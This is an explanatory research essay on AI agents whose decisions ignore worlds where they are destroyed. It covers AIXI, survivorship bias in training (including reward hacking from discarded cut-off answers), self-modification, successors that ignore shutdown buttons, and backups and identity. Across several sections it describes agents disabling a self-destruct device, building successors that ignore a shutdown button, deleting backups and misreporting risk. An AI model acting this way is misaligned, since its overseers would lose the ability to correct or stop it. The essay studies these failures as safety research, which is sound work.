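The most detailed theoretical work on this question concerns AIXI, an idealized learning agent that no real computer could run. AIXI considers every program that might be generating its observations, gives simpler programs more weight, and updates those weights as it learns. Some of these programs eventually stop producing output, and no algorithm can identify them all in advance. The probabilities AIXI assigns to its possible next observations can therefore add up to less than 1.

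Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, interpret the shortfall in AIXI's probabilities as its estimate of the chance that it is about to be destroyed, so if the probabilities add up to 0.9, that chance is 10 percent. They reason that an agent that receives no further observations can take no further actions. They prove that such an agent behaves exactly as if destruction led to a permanent state with a reward of zero, even though nobody has written that zero into the agent.

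The sign of the rewards therefore matters here too. Martin and colleagues prove that a version of the agent that knows its true environment avoids certain, immediate destruction if its rewards are never negative and some other action is worth more than zero. If all its rewards are negative, it chooses certain destruction whenever it can. Shifting the reward range from [0, 1] to [−1, 0] makes destruction the best possible outcome instead of the worst.

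They suggest that designers could use this as a tripwire, so that an agent would destroy itself once it was capable enough, before it could improve itself further. They concede that such an agent would itself be a safety risk, and that it would be hard to give it a relatively safe way to destroy itself.

AIXI has to learn how dangerous its environment is, and it can only learn from steps it survives. Suppose it starts with even odds on two hypotheses that are identical except that one includes a 10 percent chance of destruction per step and the other includes none. Each step it survives multiplies the odds on the dangerous hypothesis by 0.9. After 20 steps AIXI gives that hypothesis a probability of about 11 percent, and after 50 steps about 0.5 percent. Martin and colleagues prove that such odds can only fall, and that AIXI's estimate of its chance of destruction goes to zero even if the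 true chance does not.

Each of these updates is sound, because survival is more likely in a safe world. But AIXI can never observe its own destruction, which is the only observation that could count against safety, so if the world is dangerous, every surviving copy is overconfident. The result also covers only the actions AIXI has taken, because it becomes sure of its safety by taking risks and surviving them. In one of the paper's examples, an agent that always stays away from a cliff learns nothing about the fall, so it keeps believing that the cliff might destroy it.

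### Rescaling the missing probability

AIXI would be much closer to the survival-conditioned agent if its designers rescaled its probabilities to add up to 1. Solomonoff normalization, the standard way to do this, divides the probability of each possible next observation by the sum of those probabilities. Martin and colleagues use the rescaled probabilities only to describe the safe world that AIXI comes to believe in. When they calculate the value of an action, they leave out the missing probability without rescaling the rest, so AIXI is not survival-conditioned by design.

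Wyeth and Hutter (2025) write in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* that they know of no strong argument that the missing probability tends to match a real chance of destruction. It may only mean that some of the agent's hypotheses have stopped making predictions. They explore treating it as complete ignorance, with a pessimistic rule that assumes the worst possible continuation. They suggest that an alternative might be to look for a philosophically justified way of normalizing.

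One of Wyeth and Hutter's examples shows how much the choice matters. At each step, an agent can take a safe action that earns 1, or a perilous one that earns 2 but has a 50 percent chance of ending everything before the reward arrives. The first reward counts at half its value, the second at a quarter, and so on. They calculate the first row of the table, and the other two rows follow from their definitions.

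| Treatment of the missing probability | Always safe | Always perilous |
|---|---|---|
| Destruction, with no further reward | 1 | 0.67 |
| Ignorance, assuming the lowest possible rewards | 1 | 1.33 |
| Rescaled to add up to 1 | 1 | 2 |

The pessimistic agent takes the perilous action because the lowest reward in this example is 1, so the worst future it considers is one in which it keeps earning that reward. If a designer mistakes the missing probability for a flaw in the predictor when it is a risk of destruction, either of the last two treatments could make the agent reckless.

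Normalizing one step at a time is still weaker than averaging over whole runs that survive. In the standard lottery with destruction on losing, if the device acts before the agent observes the result, the only possible next observation is a win, and rescaling gives the plan a value of 100. If the agent observes the loss first, that observation keeps its 99 percent probability, and the destruction that follows leaves no observations to rescale. So this agent would gain only from devices that act before it can observe the result.

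### Learning from the runs that survived

Real systems learn from records rather than running AIXI, and records can leave out failures. Suppose developers have made 1,000 attempts at a safe job, which always earns 10, and 1,000 at a gamble, which earns 15 one time in ten and otherwise destroys the agent and its log. They are left with 1,000 records of the safe job and 100 of the gamble.

| Training method | What the agent learns to do |
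|---|---|
| Average the reward of each action over all 2,000 attempts, with destruction at 0 | Take the safe job (10 against 1.5) |
| Average the reward of each action over the surviving records | Gamble (15 against 10) |
| Copy every surviving record | Gamble 9 percent of the time |
| Copy only the records that earned more than 12 | Always gamble |

An agent that copies every surviving record becomes more cautious, because it copies each action in proportion to how often that action leaves a record. If it then made new attempts and trained on the survivors again, it would gamble only about 1 percent of the time. Fine-tuning a language model on its own successful attempts works the same way if success is simply pass or fail. Training can instead favor the gamble when the method compares average scores among the survivors, or when it copies only attempts with exceptional scores that the safe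 action can't reach.

The developers could repair the second method by recording how many attempts they started as well as how many finished. *Arrive and Survive* (2026) describes a method for training robots that makes a correction of this kind. The agents learn to reach goals by comparing the states that follow an action with states that don't. When failures end some runs early, the comparison leaves out the futures lost to failure, so the agent systematically overestimates its prospects. The method restores the missing probability during learning and adds the logarithm of the chance of survival when the agent chooses its actions. In the notation used for lotteries, log(A/S) + log S = log A, so a correction of this form cancels the division by S. The corrected agents survived more often and reached their goals more often, and the only extra information they needed was whether each run had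 ended in failure.

Training data that leaves out failures can also give an agent false beliefs about the world. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) tested models that predict what a self-driving car will see next. Half a second before a recorded collision, two existing models, Vista and GEM, predicted the collision in only 9 and 12 percent of scenes, while the paper's own model did so in 86 percent. In most of the other scenes, the older models predicted something harmless instead. A planner that relied on them would take too many risks even if it valued destruction correctly, because it would underestimate the chance of a collision, much as AIXI underestimates its chance of destruction after a run of lucky escapes.

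### Cut-off runs in language-model training

The closest thing to a survival-conditioned objective in current practice is a setting used when training language models to reason. Developers limit the length of the model's answers, and any answer that exceeds the limit is cut off before the final result. Scoring a cut-off answer as wrong may penalize sound reasoning that ran long, so a 2025 training recipe called DAPO leaves such answers out. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the formula, which multiplies each answer's contribution by 1 if it finished and by 0 if it did not, then divides the total by the length of the finished answers alone.

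*Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) works out what this does to the objective. If a correct answer earns 1 and everything else earns 0, the average reward on a problem is

chance of finishing × accuracy of the finished answers.

The formula A = S × (A/S) applies here too, with S standing for finishing instead of survival. Leaving out the cut-off answers makes training focus on A/S and neglect S.

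The training method, a version of GRPO, generates a group of answers to the same problem and compares each one's reward with the group's average. Answers above the average become more likely and those below it less likely. In the strictest variant that the Skywork team tried, the average covered only the finished answers, and each cut-off answer counted as exactly equal to that average. The survival-conditioned agent values destruction in the same way. Apart from a scaling factor, the resulting updates are those that would raise A/S.

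The team trained a 7-billion-parameter model with a limit of about 8,000 tokens (words or parts of words). In a closely related run at the same limit, about 40 percent of answers were cut off at first. With the strict variant, finished answers became more accurate, but overall accuracy kept falling and the share of cut-off answers kept growing. The team calls this a form of reward hacking, which means scoring well on the training signal without doing the task better. When the team scored cut-off answers as wrong, overall accuracy rose and fewer answers were cut off, but the accuracy of finished answers fell sharply at first. A middle variant, which included cut-off answers in the average but did not train on them, gave results in between.

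*rStar2-Agent* (2025) also found that leaving out overlong answers produced more of them, and went back to giving them a negative reward. The effect does not appear everywhere. *Part I* (2025), a comparison of training techniques for reasoning models, found that leaving them out clearly helped at a limit of 8,000 tokens but tended to make answers longer at 20,000. *Breaking Training Bottlenecks* (2026) trained coding models and found that performance rose quickly and then declined when all cut-off answers were left out. Training was more stable when only selected ones were. The setting can also stop a model from learning. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a run in which so many good answers hit the limit that the setting discarded most of the data, and the reward went flat.

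Training made long answers more common because it had stopped penalizing them, not because any of these models chose to be cut off to improve an average. Many of the overlong answers in *rStar2-Agent* were simply repetitive. Still, the Skywork result shows that an ordinary training setting can unintentionally push a model towards a higher survivor average and a lower chance of finishing.

Agents that operate computers give developers more reasons to discard runs. *AgentOmnia* (2026) discards runs spoiled by failed network services, unexpected shutdowns and similar faults, because the agent did not cause them. It penalizes many of the cut-off runs, because leaving them all out might favor longer responses. Discarding faulty runs is sensible as long as the agent has no influence over the faults. If an agent could crash its own environment, for instance by using up all the memory, a crash after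 a bad start would keep that run from counting against it, and training could make such crashes more common.

### Mistaking luck for skill

Some agents learn by imitation from records of both good and bad runs, each labeled with its total reward, or return. The operator then asks for a high return, and the agent imitates past runs that had that return. Decision Transformer is the best-known example. *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) showed that this method fails when chance affects the results.

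In one example, an agent has three actions, each of which appears in a third of the records. One action always earns 1. Another earns 1 half the time but loses so much otherwise that it averages −2.5. Among the records with a return of 1, two-thirds come from the safe action and one-third from lucky gambles. An agent asked for a return of 1 copies those proportions, so it gambles a third of the time and averages −0.17. More data would not help, because the unlucky gambles are labeled with a different return.

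Paster and colleagues prove that asking an agent for a goal works reliably only if knowing that a past run reached the goal gives no extra information about how that run's random events turned out. Their fix, ESPER, groups the records so that knowing a record's group doesn't help you tell whether the run was lucky, then labels each record with its group's average return. On the gambling task, ESPER scored 1.0, the best possible average, while the ordinary return-conditioned agent scored −0.02. On the puzzle game 2048, ESPER scored 0.81 and the ordinary agent scored 0.57.

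A return-conditioned agent ignores losses it would survive as readily as losses that would destroy it. If an operator asked for a return of 100 in the standard lottery, the agent would play, because no agent that declined ever got 100. But it would have no reason to add the self-destruction device, since the device leaves the chance of getting 100 at 1 percent.

Levine's tutorial explains a related mistake in a method that treats choosing actions as a problem of inference. The method assumes that the agent has acted optimally at every step, then works out which actions it probably took. Assuming success also changes the inferred odds of events outside the agent's control, so the agent plans as if it had some influence over its luck. The value of an action becomes its immediate reward plus

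log E[exp(V)],

where V is the value of the next state and E is the average over possible next states. A single excellent outcome can dominate this average. For plain play in the standard lottery, it gives log(0.01e¹⁰⁰ + 0.99e⁹), or about 95.4, compared with 10 for declining. Levine repairs the method by fixing the odds of outside events at their true values, so that only the agent's own actions are open to inference. The lottery is then worth 9.91 again.

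Researchers sometimes want this kind of optimism. *Optimism as Risk-Seeking in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses it to develop training methods for groups of agents and proves a formal connection between optimistic values and a preference for risk. Other training methods reward luck unintentionally. *When Denser Credit Is Not Enough* (2026) examines GiGPO, which trains language-model agents by giving credit to individual steps. If an agent takes an unusual action only once and the run happens to succeed, the action gets a large positive score. The paper estimates the chance of such a lucky success from the agent's overall success rate, which rose from about 13 percent at the start of training to 88 percent at step 150. More capable agents recover from more of their bad steps, so more bad steps earn credit. The estimate is indirect, but it suggests that the problem persists as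 agents improve.

### What would make the flaw last

Training might push an agent towards survivor averages without leaving it with a lasting flaw. Casper (2020), in *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries*, proposes that even a highly capable system could have a stable weakness in how it makes decisions, and sets four conditions for one:

- designers or training can introduce it;
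- it remains in the system over time;
- it causes failures in certain rare situations;
- it does little or no harm to performance in ordinary ones.

The survival-conditioned rule fits most of this description, although Casper does not discuss it. The cut-off experiments suggest how training could introduce the rule. It leads to fatal gambles, but normal testing could easily miss it because it matches ordinary expected utility whenever the available options don't affect the chance of survival. It is much less clear whether the rule would remain.

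Casper also explains how training can determine whether an agent sticks to a plan made in advance. An agent that learns the value of each situation from present and future rewards will reconsider its plans as it goes. If training instead credits each choice with the reward from the whole run, the agent learns to follow the best overall policy. GRPO assigns credit this way, which matters because a survival-conditioned agent normally destroys itself after a loss only if it has precommitted to doing so.

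Suppose developers train an agent on the standard lottery in groups of 16 runs and discard any run that ends in destruction. In a group with one winning run and 15 losing runs that carry on, the average score is (100 + 15 × 9) / 16, or about 14.7. Each losing run scores about 5.7 below that average, so training makes carrying on after a loss less likely. Discarding a run has the same effect as giving it an average score, so a losing run that ended in destruction would not be penalized. Over many groups, the agent could learn to destroy itself after losing, without a device to force it. It would learn this slowly, because only about 15 percent of groups would contain a winner, and the other groups would have no effect. If the developers compared losing runs only with other losing runs, all the survivors would score 9 and training would not teach the agent to destroy itself.

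Training material might also instill beliefs about the agent's own existence, a method Casper calls "pedagogy". His main example is the belief that the agent is in a simulation. Developers could tell a system that they had simulated its precursors before running them for real, or give it reasons why anyone would do so. A system that believed it might be in a simulation would have reason to behave well, since its simulators might switch it off if it didn't. This belief would do little to restrain a survival-conditioned agent, because such an agent ignores the worlds where it is switched off.

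His second example is closer to branch counting. In the Sleeping Beauty problem, researchers wake a subject once if a fair coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, erasing her memory between awakenings. Each time she wakes, she says how likely heads is. Casper suggests that rewarding a system for correct answers once per experiment would teach it to say 1/2, and rewarding it at every awakening would teach it to say 1/3. The second scheme trains the system to count its own awakenings. Developers could accidentally train an agent in the same way if they ran two copies of it after one outcome of a random event and one copy after the other outcome, then trained on every copy equally.

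Casper warns that such beliefs may be unstable. A system that never noticed any simulators would gradually doubt that they existed, and one that understood decision theory might recognize the weakness and work around it. His paper is a theoretical survey and reports no experiments on whether such teaching works.

### Tests of current models

No published experiment appears to have tested whether language models ignore worlds where they are destroyed, or count branches instead of weighting them, when they make choices. The evidence from their training is about cut-off answers and lucky actions, and the tests of DReST-trained models are about how long an agent runs before shutdown.

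A single question about the standard lottery could distinguish the rules, because each favors a different option. But a language model has probably read about quantum immortality and might repeat the argument without acting on it. Training agents on a task where they could crash their own runs would be more informative. Researchers could discard the crashed runs for one group of agents and score them as failures for another, then check whether agents in the first group began to crash more often after a bad start.

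## Would an agent rewrite itself to evaluate this way, or to stop?

An agent that can edit its own code could remove a weakness that training left in it, or adopt one that training never produced. Casper's definition requires a weakness to last, and whether it does depends partly on how the agent judges its own decision rule.

### How each agent rates a change of rule

Suppose an agent will face the standard lottery tomorrow and can choose tonight which rule it will use. In the lottery, it can decline, play, or play with an automatic device that destroys it if it loses. It would decline under the measure-weighted rule, use the device under the survival-conditioned rule, and play without the device under the branch-counting rule. The table shows how its present rule values each choice.

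| Present rule | If measure-weighted tomorrow | If survival-conditioned tomorrow | If branch-counting tomorrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure-weighted | 10 | 1 | 9.91 |
| Survival-conditioned | 10 | 100 | 9.91 |
| Branch-counting | 10 | 50 | 54.5 |

Each agent does best by keeping its rule, because a future self with the same rule will pick the option the agent already ranks highest.

An agent might still change its rule if it were compensated. *Proper value learning through indifference* sets the compensation at the difference between the expected effects of staying the same and of changing, measured by the agent's present values. The measure-weighted agent would need 9 units to become survival-conditioned, but only 0.09 to become a branch counter. The 9 units are enough only if they also have value in the worlds where the agent is destroyed. If only a surviving agent could use the compensation,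 it would have to be 900 units, because the agent would survive in only 1 percent of outcomes.

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) proves that an agent that maximizes expected utility will make only harmless changes to its code, such as speeding up its calculations. The proof assumes that the agent correctly predicts how a change will affect its later actions and judges the results by its present utility function. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) had already concluded that an agent will not choose to modify its utility function, but Everitt and colleagues point out that the earlier proof shows only that one of the agent's best plans leaves that function unmodified.

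The result needs both conditions. A measure-weighted agent that overlooked the effect of the rewrite would expect to decline tomorrow whichever rule it installed, so it would value both rules at 10 and might become survival-conditioned by accident. An agent that judged the future by the standard it would have by then might make the change deliberately, because the new rule would give its plan a value of 100. It could do even better by giving every situation the highest possible utility. In an example from Everitt and colleagues, a chess program finds a bug that lets it permanently set its own utility to 1, and then has no reason to look for good moves.

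### After the draw

The theorem doesn't cover the survival-conditioned agent, whose ranking of plans can change as the lottery proceeds. Suppose the agent has lost and the device is about to destroy it. If the device is perfect, leaving the device alone has no defined value. If the device fails once in a million times and leaves the agent damaged, an outcome valued at −50, then leaving the device alone is worth −50, because the agent counts only outcomes it survives. Disabling the device is worth 9, so the agent would give up as much as 59 units to disable it.

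An agent that foresees this will decline the lottery unless it can bind itself in advance, for example by editing its own code so that it won't interfere with the device.

Causal decision theory, which judges an action only by what the action causes, gives agents that use it a similar reason to rewrite themselves. In Newcomb's problem, a predictor has put a large prize in a closed box only if it expected the agent to leave a visible $1,000 behind. A causal agent takes the $1,000, since its choice can't change what is in the closed box, and finds that box empty. Arbital's *Son of CDT* explains that if this agent could program a new agent to face the problem later, it would write a different kind of agent.

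The survival-conditioned agent could write a successor that maximizes ordinary expected utility but values destruction at, say, 50. For that successor, playing the lottery and destroying itself if it loses has an expected utility of 0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × 50 = 50.5, compared with 10 for declining. If it lost, it would destroy itself without any device to force it, because it values destruction at 50 and surviving the loss at 9. Any value for destruction between about 9.1 and 100 would produce the same behavior in this lottery.

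The value a successor assigns to destruction matters if someone might cancel the lottery and leave the successor with 10. One that valued destruction at 9.5 would accept the 10, while one that valued it at 50 would destroy itself. If the chance of cancellation is 50 percent, the survival-conditioned agent values the first successor at about 10.9 and the second at 100, because the second survives only if it wins. The agent would therefore write the second, more reckless successor. That successor is an ordinary expected-utility maximizer, so it would have no reason to change back.

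Rewriting doesn't remove every fault, because the old agent designs the new one. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) describes a causal agent that can rewrite itself but still gives in to some forms of blackmail.

### Whether a sure loss would convert a branch counter

The branch-counting agent has a better reason to change its rule. In the earlier example, it buys a bet for 0.50 when it counts two branches and sells it for 0.01 when it counts a hundred. If it foresees both trades, it expects to lose 0.49 in every branch, so it prefers any rule that avoids one of the trades.

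The branch-counting agent could rewrite itself to weight branches by measure, and then never buy the bet, or to keep its first count permanently, and then buy the bet and refuse to sell. Before the draw, it judges both replacements by counting two branches. At a price of 0.50, it values both at 0. At a price of 0.40, it values the permanent count at 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.10 and measure-weighting at 0, so it chooses the permanent count. It makes the same choice in the standard lottery, by 54.5 to 10.

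The threat of a sure loss therefore gives the agent a reason to stop recounting branches, but not to start weighting them. The new agent would be safe from the bookmaker but would still pay 0.40 for a bet with a 1 percent chance of paying 1. The count it makes permanent also depends on when it edits its code. If it did so after the losing branch had split into 99 but before looking at the result, it would judge the replacements by counting a hundred branches and would keep that count.

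The agent could also edit its code to remove its ability to reconsider, which would let it carry out its plan to make ten measurements after a win.

### Successors that ignore the button

An agent can also pass on a different rule when it builds other machines. Soares and colleagues wanted an agent with a shutdown button to build only machines that also obey the button, and found that their 2015 indifference design completely fails to meet this requirement. In their example, the agent begins a construction project and writes the software for the heavy machinery. It can write software that safely stops the machines when someone presses the button, or software that ignores the button.

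Suppose the obedient software takes slightly longer to write, which lowers the agent's ordinary utility from 10 to 9.99. If someone presses the button, the shutdown utility is 0 with the obedient software and −1,000 with the other software, since the machines then keep running. The correction term is the average ordinary utility when no one presses the button minus the average shutdown utility when someone does.

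| | Obedient software | Software that ignores the button |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary utility without a press | 9.99 | 10 |
| Shutdown utility after a press | 0 | −1,000 |
| Correction added after a press | 9.99 | 1,010 |
| Total after a press | 9.99 | 10 |

The correction offsets the entire loss of 1,000, so the agent prefers the dangerous software whether or not anyone presses the button. Soares and colleagues prove that the agent always prefers whichever action has the higher average ordinary utility without a press, no matter how small the advantage or how much worse the action scores on the shutdown utility.

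The theorem also applies when the agent rewrites its own code, so the agent would drop its shutdown behavior to save a moment of computing time. It would still reject a successor that gave up utility to block the button, but it would accept one that ignored the button without losing any utility.

Soares and colleagues trace the failure to two of their own requirements. They want the agent to act exactly like an ordinary maximizer until someone presses the button, and an ordinary maximizer would give up nothing to keep the button working. They also reject making the agent preserve its ability to shut down above all else, because it might then use valuable resources to check repeatedly that it still could.

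Armstrong had considered the problem in 2010. He treated his correction as a filter, F, that turns an ordinary utility function u into an indifferent one, v = F(u). Applying the filter again changes nothing, so F(v) = v. In the standard lottery, for example, the filter makes an explosion after a loss worth 9, the same as surviving the loss, so a second correction would add 9 − 9 = 0. The designers can therefore test any new utility function the AI proposes by running it through the filter and seeing whether it changes.

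Armstrong expected an AI with a filtered utility function to replace it only with another filtered one, unless something outside gave it a reason not to, such as another agent that had sworn to blow up AIs with filtered utilities. But he warned that this is "not automatically true" and offered no proof. The AI could also keep the filter and still defeat its purpose. The filter changes utilities only in worlds where the random event that controls the explosives takes place, so the AI could raise the utility of turning against its makers in all the other worlds. Soares and colleagues say that Armstrong's later version of the design avoids the problem they raise about successors but still takes bad gambles.

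Later proposals are designed to give the agent a reason to build obedient successors. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) relies on the tendency Everitt and colleagues describe, for an agent to protect its reward function. If that function includes the shutdown behavior, the agent will pass the behavior on. The paper also argues that all likely advanced agents would avoid building helpers that nobody can stop. This is a prediction about which agents people will build, so it is much weaker than a proof about every agent.

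Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, first lets the agent refuse any shutdown or change of goal without using resources, so it has no reason to spend them on preventing one in other ways. The agent's reward for each action is then what the action would achieve if the agent refused, plus a small bonus for accepting. To cover successors, Hudson subtracts a penalty for creating any agent that isn't corrigible in the same way. The penalty is larger than the greatest possible difference in value between two actions, so no gain on the construction project could outweigh it.

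Hudson's proof assumes a known list of the actions that create such agents. Hudson doesn't fully define these actions in the paper, but suggests approximating the list for now with actions that train a neural network on a goal without the property. An agent could get around an incomplete list by building a successor in an unlisted way. The paper's experiments cover shutdown and changes of goal, but not the creation of successors.

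### What counts as survival for a program with copies

So far, we have assumed that the agent has no copies, so destroying it leaves nothing behind. But a program can have backups, so the survival-conditioned formula needs a rule for whether an outcome counts as survival when one copy remains.

If one surviving copy is enough for a world to count, the lottery plan requires the agent to erase every copy that loses. A single backup that always escapes leaves a survivor with 9 after every loss, so the plan is worth 9.91 and the agent declines. If the device instead tries to erase all the copies after a loss, but each has an independent 10 percent chance of escaping, the plan is worth about 17.3 with one copy and 10.4 with ten. With 23 copies, at least one escapes often enough that declining is better.

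An ordinary agent would usually want more backups, but the survival-conditioned agent would want to delete its backups before it played. Operators could remove its reason to play by keeping copies that it couldn't reach. This protection fails if the agent counts only its own running process as itself, because it could then stop that process after a loss and value the plan at 100, even though a backup would carry on with the 9.

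*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) uses a stricter test, in which an agent survives only if its code stays intact, so any edit would count as destruction. The survival-conditioned agent would then need no explosives or shutdown button, because it could precommit to changing one line of its code after a loss, or arrange for its operators to retrain it whenever it lost. Hudson notes that changing an agent's goal can be seen as shutting it down and replacing it with a different agent, so a designer who took that view literally could create this problem by accident.

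Some views of identity don't give the yes-or-no answer the formula requires. In Cold Takes' *What counts as death*, the writer says he would be all of his copies in one sense and none in another, and would care about them as he normally cares about his future selves. A designer could represent this kind of view by giving a remaining copy partial importance, as in Chew's weighted utility theory. If a backup that always escaped had an importance of 0.1 after a loss, the plan would again be worth about 17.3, so the agent would play.

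### Whether the reasoning defeats itself

In *Anthropically Blind*, King criticizes a related way of reasoning about one's own survival, called the "anthropic shadow". This is the idea that observers who survive a danger learn little about how dangerous it was, because they could not have observed anything else. King argues that the idea is reflectively inconsistent, meaning that an agent that used it to plan ahead would choose not to use it later.

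King asks the agent to choose a policy before the danger arrives. He replaces death with an imaginary state in which the agent still exists but cannot act, and gives that state the same utility as death. The agent has the same effect on the world in both cases, so the same policy is best in both. King calls this principle "ghosts are as good as gone". In the imaginary case, the agent never stops existing, so it has no reason to treat its survival as special evidence.

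His example is a coin that is equally likely to be fair or to land on "zero" every time. Before each toss, the agent states a probability p that the coin will land on "one". It earns 1,000 × (1 − (p − x)²) for a friend, where x is the result. The friend keeps the earnings even if the agent is destroyed. A "one" destroys the agent and ends the game.

After seven zeros, an agent that learned nothing from surviving would still think the coin as likely to be fair as not, and would say 25 percent. An ordinary update gives 1 in 258, because a fair coin has only a 1 in 128 chance of producing seven zeros. At the start of the game, the agent can calculate that a policy of saying 25 percent at this point would lose it about 30 units on average, so it commits to saying 1 in 258. Thomas (2024, *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*) also rejects the claim that the shadow biases estimates of catastrophic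 risk based on the historical record.

One commenter objected by describing a game in which the agent is destroyed only if several coins all land on "one". After surviving many rounds, the agent might face a one-in-four chance of destruction in the next. King replied that the calculation would be the same if the agent won a diamond instead of being destroyed, so it doesn't depend on anything special about death.

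King's argument works against a mistaken belief, but not against the survival-conditioned agent's preferences. King assumes an agent that maximizes expected utility and assigns a utility to the states in which it no longer exists. The survival-conditioned agent doesn't use that utility, so replacing destruction with the do-nothing state changes its choices. If losing the lottery puts it in a permanent do-nothing state worth 0, and it counts that as surviving, it values the plan at 1, but if the device destroys it instead, it values the plan at 100. A commenter who extended King's argument to quantum immortality added the condition that the agent must care about branches according to the Born rule, which this agent doesn't do.

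In the coin game, the survival-conditioned agent would know that the next toss had a 1 in 258 chance of destroying it, but it would report a chance of 0. This is because it would average its score only over the outcomes in which the coin landed on "zero", and the score in those outcomes, 1,000 × (1 − p²), is highest when p is 0. It would choose the same policy before the game began, so King's charge of inconsistency would not apply. Its operators could get an accurate figure by having it forecast the same coin in a game that could destroy only some other agent.
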